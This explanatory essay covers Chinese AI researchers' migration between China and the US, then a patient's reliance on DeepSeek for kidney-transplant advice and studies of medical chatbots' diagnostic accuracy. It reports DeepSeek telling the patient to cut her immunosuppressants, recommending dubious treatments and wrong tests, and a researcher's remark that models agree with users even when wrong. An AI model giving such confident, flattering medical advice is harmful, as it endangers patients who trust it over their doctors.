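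DeepSeek drew most of its staff from people who had never left China, but foreign experience seems to have been more common among its most important researchers. In the update, 31 people had worked on all seven papers, and only ten of them had spent their whole recorded careers in China. The 80 authors with American affiliations were also the most cited group.

Both reports stress that most authors who had been to the United States ended up in China. In the update, 70.3 percent of those who had moved between countries did so. This figure can't show how likely a Chinese graduate of an American university is to go home, because everyone in the sample had written papers for a company in Hangzhou. Chinese researchers who went to America and stayed at Google would not appear in it.

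Some of the career histories are also doubtful. The 2025 study puts Liang Wenfeng, who made his career in China, among people who moved back and forth between China and the United States, and it places some DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company. OpenAlex most likely merged different people with the same name, which happens easily when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. Such mistakes give people foreign jobs they never had, so the true share who never left China may be higher than 55 percent. The study also errs in the other direction, because someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing anything would count as never having left.

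Zegart and Johnston dispute the popular belief that DeepSeek relied on inexperienced people. The median member of its core team had 501 citations, against 338 for the 265 people who wrote a report on OpenAI's o1 model. But the comparison is between DeepSeek's most productive people and everyone on OpenAI's list, and the median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249. Popular AI papers collect citations quickly, so a researcher can have several hundred and still be a recent graduate, as Zhou described.

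The lists also include people who aren't researchers. The V3 paper names 30 people in data annotation and 17 in business and compliance.

### The researchers who stayed in America

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) went back to a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere.

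That is close to the long-term rate of about 90 percent for Chinese students who came to America for doctorates. A sample of only 100 people could easily be off by several points in either direction, but it is good enough to rule out a mass departure. The few who left were important, though, including Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi.

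Zhou's May 2026 feature is about the kind of people who stayed or had come more recently. She booked five nights at the "Facebook House", a former home of Mark Zuckerberg, interviewed more than two dozen people, and reported on their world at NeurIPS and in California. In an extract published by Longreads, a man called Elvis has Zuckerberg's old room, and his younger brother is working on his own AI startup. Another resident gave Zhou a pitying look and told her "That's okay" when Zhou said she worked in the media and wasn't founding a company.

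Zhou found huge pay and intense devotion to the work among the researchers. "Everything else has become irrelevant," one person told her. Many believed in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can. They also feared suspicion and unemployment. Foreigners on work visas who lose their jobs may have to leave the country unless they find another employer.

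Chinese researchers had earlier reasons to fear suspicion. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Prosecutors had brought a series of cases against Chinese researchers, and many of the cases collapsed. Engineers also described customs officers confiscating and searching electronic devices. Most people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample stayed anyway, which suggests that good jobs and research opportunities outweighed the strain.

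The feature portrays a house full of aspiring founders, who are hardly typical. Of the 87 people who stayed in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 40 were professors and only three had founded startups in the United States. But American laboratories depend heavily on Chinese researchers. Damien Ma, who leads research at Carnegie China, collected examples for the Washington Post in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a leaked list showed that half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, and 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

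### Staying put and coming home

Zhou's two articles are about different groups of Chinese AI researchers, so they don't conflict. The February article is mostly about young people deciding whether to start a career in America, while the May feature is about people who had already moved there. Most of those in America could stay even as fewer new graduates join them.

The best evidence on new graduates is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They traced more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Of those with a first degree from China, 69 percent worked in China, up from 57 percent in 2022. Among all the researchers, 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, compared with 27 percent and 46 percent in 2022.

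The two years are not perfectly comparable. The researchers used a much smaller random sample for 2022, and authors with full career histories for 2025. These authors reported their own histories on the conference's submission platform, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). If people in one country fill in their profiles more carefully, that country will look stronger. But a 12-point rise in the share who work in China is large, and it matches what Zhou's sources had told her.

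Carnegie's percentages also show that the change came from growth in the number of researchers who studied and worked in China, and didn't require a mass departure from America. In 2022, 46 percent of the researchers had a first degree from China, and 43 percent of those worked abroad, or about 20 percent of the whole group. By 2025, 57 percent had a first degree from China, and 31 percent of those worked abroad, or about 18 percent of the whole group.

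China was producing so many AI researchers that graduates of its universities could make up a growing share of researchers at American laboratories even as a larger proportion of them stayed at home. Citing the Paulson Institute, KrASIA reported that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Ma and Yang found that the share had risen by four points by 2025, which would make it about 42 percent. The United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers from other countries in the 2025 sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729.

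Zhou's February headline is therefore accurate about the direction of change, but Silicon Valley has not lost its appeal, and many of China's best researchers still end up in the United States. Zhou told CJR that before DeepSeek she, too, had assumed that they tended to do so.

Ma and Yang think tighter American visa rules, especially for Chinese graduate students in science, are one likely reason more people stay in China, along with the growth of jobs there. The Trump administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers, while Chinese AI and chip firms are giving engineers shares to keep them, Stan reported. Ma wants Washington to revoke the order from Trump's first term that restricts Chinese graduate students. Any effect of visa policy on the laboratories will be slow, because a doctorate takes about five years. A student who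 decided in 2025 not to start one in California would otherwise have been looking for a job there in about 2030.

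## A patient who made DeepSeek her doctor

Zhou's mother, a 57-year-old retired music teacher with a transplanted kidney, lives in a small city in eastern China. She began asking DeepSeek's chatbot about her health in February 2025, the same month Zhou's article on the company's researchers came out. Zhou told her mother's story in *My mom and Dr. DeepSeek*, which Rest of World published in September 2025.

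The essay offers unusually good evidence about how one person uses a chatbot. Zhou quoted from the written record of the conversations and, with her mother's consent, showed excerpts to two American kidney specialists. But the essay covers a single case, and Zhou writes as a worried daughter as well as a reporter.

Longreads (2025) recommended Zhou's essay on 3 September, mainly for its portrait of her mother's isolation and uncertainty. The Guardian printed it in late October, as Zhou announced on Bluesky. It won an Online Journalism Award for reporting on AI, in the small-newsroom category. It was one of the judges' favourites, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *My mom and Dr. DeepSeek*.

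### From the hospital to the couch

Doctors diagnosed Zhou's mother with chronic kidney disease in 2004. Her kidneys eventually failed, and she did her own dialysis at home until she received a transplant in 2020. The transplant was only partly successful, and she has since had malnutrition, borderline diabetes and trouble sleeping.

Every few months she takes a high-speed train to Hangzhou, an hour and a half away, and spends the night in a hotel. At seven the next morning she queues with hundreds of others for a blood test. When the results arrive in the afternoon, she sees a specialist for three minutes, or five if she is lucky. He skims the reports, types a prescription and calls the next patient.

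She first messaged DeepSeek on 2 February and sometimes spent hours chatting with it. She asked about blood test results, a numb finger, blurry vision and whether she could eat pecans. She uploaded lab reports and an ultrasound report on the new kidney, and the chatbot replied with treatment plans, tables and encouragement. It also kept reminding her to see real doctors.

In March, DeepSeek suggested that Zhou's mother take less of her immunosuppressants, and she did. These drugs keep the body from attacking a transplanted organ. Too low a dose can lead to rejection, while too high a dose leaves the patient open to infection, so doctors normally adjust it using blood tests. Zhou doesn't say how much her mother cut the dose or report any medical consequence. Her mother also bought green tea extract and lotus root starch on the chatbot's recommendation.

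In April she asked DeepSeek how much longer the kidney would last. It said three to five years, which sent her into a spiral of anxiety.

### The kidney specialists' review

Joel Topf, who teaches at Oakland University in Michigan, objected to DeepSeek's suggestion that she treat her anaemia with erythropoietin, a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. He said it could raise the risk of cancer and other complications. Doctors do give the hormone to some kidney patients, so the mistake was probably recommending it to her. Topf judged several other treatments unproven, unnecessary or potentially harmful, and called some of the advice a "kind of fantasy".

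He would also have answered the question about her kidney differently. He tells patients what fraction of people will be on dialysis in two or five years. If, for example, 30 of every 100 similar patients need dialysis within five years, a doctor can't tell which 30, and most of the 100 will do better than a forecast of three to five years implies.

Melanie Hoenig, a kidney specialist at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, found the dietary advice more or less reasonable. But DeepSeek had suggested completely wrong blood tests and confused the original diagnosis with a very rare kidney disease. She called the result "sort of gibberish, frankly", and said a layperson would struggle to tell the hallucinations from the sound suggestions. The sensible dietary advice may make the errors more dangerous, because it gives the patient a reason to trust them.

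The essay doesn't include either doctor's opinion of the reduced immunosuppressants, which look like the riskiest change she made. No one reviewed her three-minute hospital appointments in the same way, so the doctors' review is good evidence that DeepSeek made serious mistakes, but it can't show how DeepSeek's advice compared with the care she was getting.

### Why she kept using it

When Zhou told her mother what the specialists had said, her mother wasn't surprised. She had noticed DeepSeek contradicting itself, and knew that its training data came from all over the internet. She had already stopped eating the lotus root starch, but she continued to consult the chatbot.

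She used DeepSeek partly because it was free, had no queue and answered every follow-up question. Another reason was that in the specialist's office she felt like a schoolgirl expecting a scolding and worried that her questions annoyed him. She suspected that he cared more about patient numbers and income from prescriptions than about her. She said DeepSeek made her feel "like an equal".

Her suspicion has some basis in how Chinese hospitals earn money. According to Zhou, public hospitals get only about 10 percent of their budgets from the government, and doctors on low salaries receive bonuses only if their departments make a profit. Some doctors see more than 100 patients a day. At five minutes each, 100 patients would take more than eight hours.

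She also had few people to ask. She and Zhou's father, a doctor, had separated three years earlier, and Zhou, their only child, lived in New York. Zhou called every week or two, but her mother rarely called her for fear of interrupting. "At least it gives me an answer," her mother said of DeepSeek. She even asked it about English grammar because she thought those questions would annoy her daughter.

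Other people in the essay had similar reasons. The mother of one of Zhou's friends, a 62-year-old in Nanjing with depression and anxiety, can't afford in-person therapy and confides in DeepSeek about her marriage. The friend, who lives in Washington, used to call her every day but found it hard to keep up. A photographer in Chengdu, who asks DeepSeek about her parents' ailments, said it made them feel better cared for than doctors did. The complaint isn't limited to China. When the essay was posted on the programmers' forum Hacker News in January 2026, one commenter wrote that ChatGPT was better than most doctors, who don't really listen.

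Andrew Bean, a doctoral candidate at Oxford who studies medical chatbots, told Zhou that language models tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. A patient who enjoys leading the conversation may therefore hear her own guesses confirmed. A good doctor sometimes has to disappoint a patient, which a program that always encourages her is poorly suited to do.

DeepSeek did not completely replace her doctors. In late June, a test at a local hospital showed a low white blood cell count. DeepSeek suggested follow-up tests, and a local doctor ordered them. Zhou urged her to see the specialist in Hangzhou, who was best qualified to interpret the tests, as soon as possible. The chatbot had made her more reluctant to go, and she refused at first, saying the thought of the crowded hospital gave her a headache, but she eventually agreed.

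She had looked for medical advice online long before DeepSeek existed. In the 2000s she searched Baidu, which later faced a scandal over a student who died after trying an unproven therapy he found through a sponsored link. Later she picked up obscure dietary tips from WeChat influencers. DeepSeek replaced these sources for her at least as much as it replaced her doctor.

### AI doctors in hospitals and apps

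Hundreds of Chinese hospitals had also built DeepSeek's R1 into their work since January 2025, according to official announcements cited by Zhou. Their systems collect patients' initial complaints, write up charts and suggest diagnoses. A hospital in Sichuan province introduced a model that plans orthopaedic surgery from scans, and one in Beijing developed a chatbot for questions about urinary stones. An announcement shows that a hospital has installed a system, but not how often its doctors use it or whether patients benefit.

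Technology companies also offered AI doctors directly to the public. The payment app Alipay had 200 of them, some modelled on real people. They gave basic treatment advice, interpreted medical reports and helped users book appointments with human doctors. Tian Jishun, a gynaecologist in Hangzhou who lent his persona to one, admitted that it was lacking and compared it to the first iPhone. A primary care chatbot from the startup Zuoshou Yisheng, based on Alibaba's Qwen models, had spoken with about 500,000 people, according to its founder, Zhang Chao.

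China bans AI doctors from issuing prescriptions, but Zhou found little oversight of their advice. The ban leaves a large gap, because DeepSeek could change Zhou's mother's treatment without prescribing anything. She already had the drugs at home and could take fewer of them.

Companies therefore set many of their own limits. Zhang's chatbot doesn't answer questions about medicines for children, and his staff check its replies for questionable advice. He was confident in it overall, telling Zhou that medicine has no correct answer and that what matters is how much the chatbot helps. Topf and Hoenig's review is a good reply to this, because although some medical questions are matters of judgement, a patient's original diagnosis is a fact that a chatbot can get wrong.

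Supporters hope that AI will bring better care to places like the mother's home town. Wei Lijia, an economist at Wuhan University, told Zhou that patients like the mother might no longer need to travel to big cities. His research found that AI help reduced overtreatment and improved doctors' work outside their specialties. This supports giving AI to a local doctor, who can reject a bad suggestion, much more strongly than giving it to a patient alone. Lu Tang, who studies the ethics of medical AI at Texas A&M University, warned that models developed in Beijing or Shanghai might not work well for a peasant in a mountain village.

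### From exam questions to conversations

Companies often present exam results as evidence of medical skill. In May 2025, Alibaba announced that its health chatbot had passed China's medical qualification exams in 12 disciplines. An exam question describes the relevant symptoms in correct medical terms and often lists the possible answers. But a patient may not know which symptoms matter, so the doctor has to find out by asking.

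In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) measured the difference using 2,000 written cases across 12 specialties, including 1,800 based on American medical licensing questions. A language model played the patient in everyday language, based on the written case. The model under test asked it questions and then made a diagnosis. Another model marked the answers, and medical experts checked samples of the work.

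The table shows how often GPT-4, the best of the four models in the main comparison, made the right diagnosis.

| Information GPT-4 received | Choosing from four answers | No answers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Conversation with follow-up questions | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Patient's initial description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| Written summary of the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |

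GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82 percent on exam questions to 26.4 percent in conversations without suggested answers. When it had four answers to choose from, conversation lowered its accuracy by 19.3 points, and summarizing everything the simulated patient had revealed in one paragraph recovered only 4.2 of them. Most of the remaining loss probably came from details that GPT-4 never drew out of the patient.

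GPT-4 is now several generations old. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes an April 2026 study of 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 standardised cases. All reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses along the way. The researchers supplied the case information in stages, so the models didn't have to get it from a patient.

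### The Oxford trial

Zhou also cited an early version of a trial in which Bean and others at Oxford had members of the public use chatbots. Bean, Payne and colleagues published the final version, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), in Nature Medicine that February.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they would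 normally use at home. Most of the control group used internet searches or their own knowledge.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming conditions, where the control group had 1.76 times their odds of success. This is a stronger finding than the one in Zhou's essay, which said chatbot users did no better.

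In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69 percent of conversations across the three models, some 26 percentage points less than when the models worked alone. Participants often left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Participants also left relevant conditions out of their final answers after a chatbot had mentioned them, which lowered the rate by at least another 34 points. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions, only about a third of them correct, and users were poor at choosing among them.

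Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with language models in place of the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and their scores on particular scenarios did not predict how well real people had done. Any study that uses simulated patients, including the one by Johri and colleagues, may therefore overstate how well a model works for real people, though it can still reveal the model's weaknesses.

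On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that chatbots "still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions but not for deciding what to do, which the groups did equally well. It ran in 2024 with models that are now old, and its participants acted out common illnesses. Zhou's mother had lived with her disease for two decades and could upload her own lab reports, so she probably left out less than a participant following a script. But her case was much more complicated, and many of her questions were about treatment, which the trial didn't cover.

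### Microsoft's simulated cases

The strongest results in AI's favour come from Microsoft. Zhou's essay mentioned the company's June 2025 claim that an AI system could diagnose cases four times more accurately than doctors. In October 2026, Microsoft AI announced newer results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and published the study in *Science*.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) described an earlier version of the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system begins with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each with an estimated price, before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file answers only what it is asked. If the file doesn't include the result of a test, the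 model makes up a plausible one.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth watches costs and a fifth checks the work. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6 percent alone, at $7,850 per case, and 79.9 percent within MAI-DxO, at $2,397. With a model that good, MAI-DxO cut costs sharply but added little accuracy unless the researchers allowed it to spend more.

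In the 2026 results, MAI-DxO was right on 83 percent of the difficult cases. General doctors scored 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases, did not take part. The emergency cases are therefore the fairer comparison for general doctors.

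These results answer part of the criticism that chatbots only do well on exams, because MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. But it got its information from a program that had the complete file and replied in clinical language. It didn't have to deal with someone who forgot a symptom, misunderstood a question or ignored the right answer, as the Oxford participants did. It also didn't have to manage a transplant patient's drugs for months after the diagnosis. As EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out, the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

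A similar limit applies to a study Zhou cited, since published in Science, in which OpenAI's models outperformed doctors using records from a real emergency room. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey said the models produced second opinions on possible diagnoses but did not manage patients or make decisions in real time.

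Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess, Hoenig's hospital, on a study of MAI-DxO with real patients in emergency and hospital care. Since Microsoft presents the system as an aid to medical staff, the study may provide more evidence about doctors who use AI than about patients who consult a chatbot on their own.
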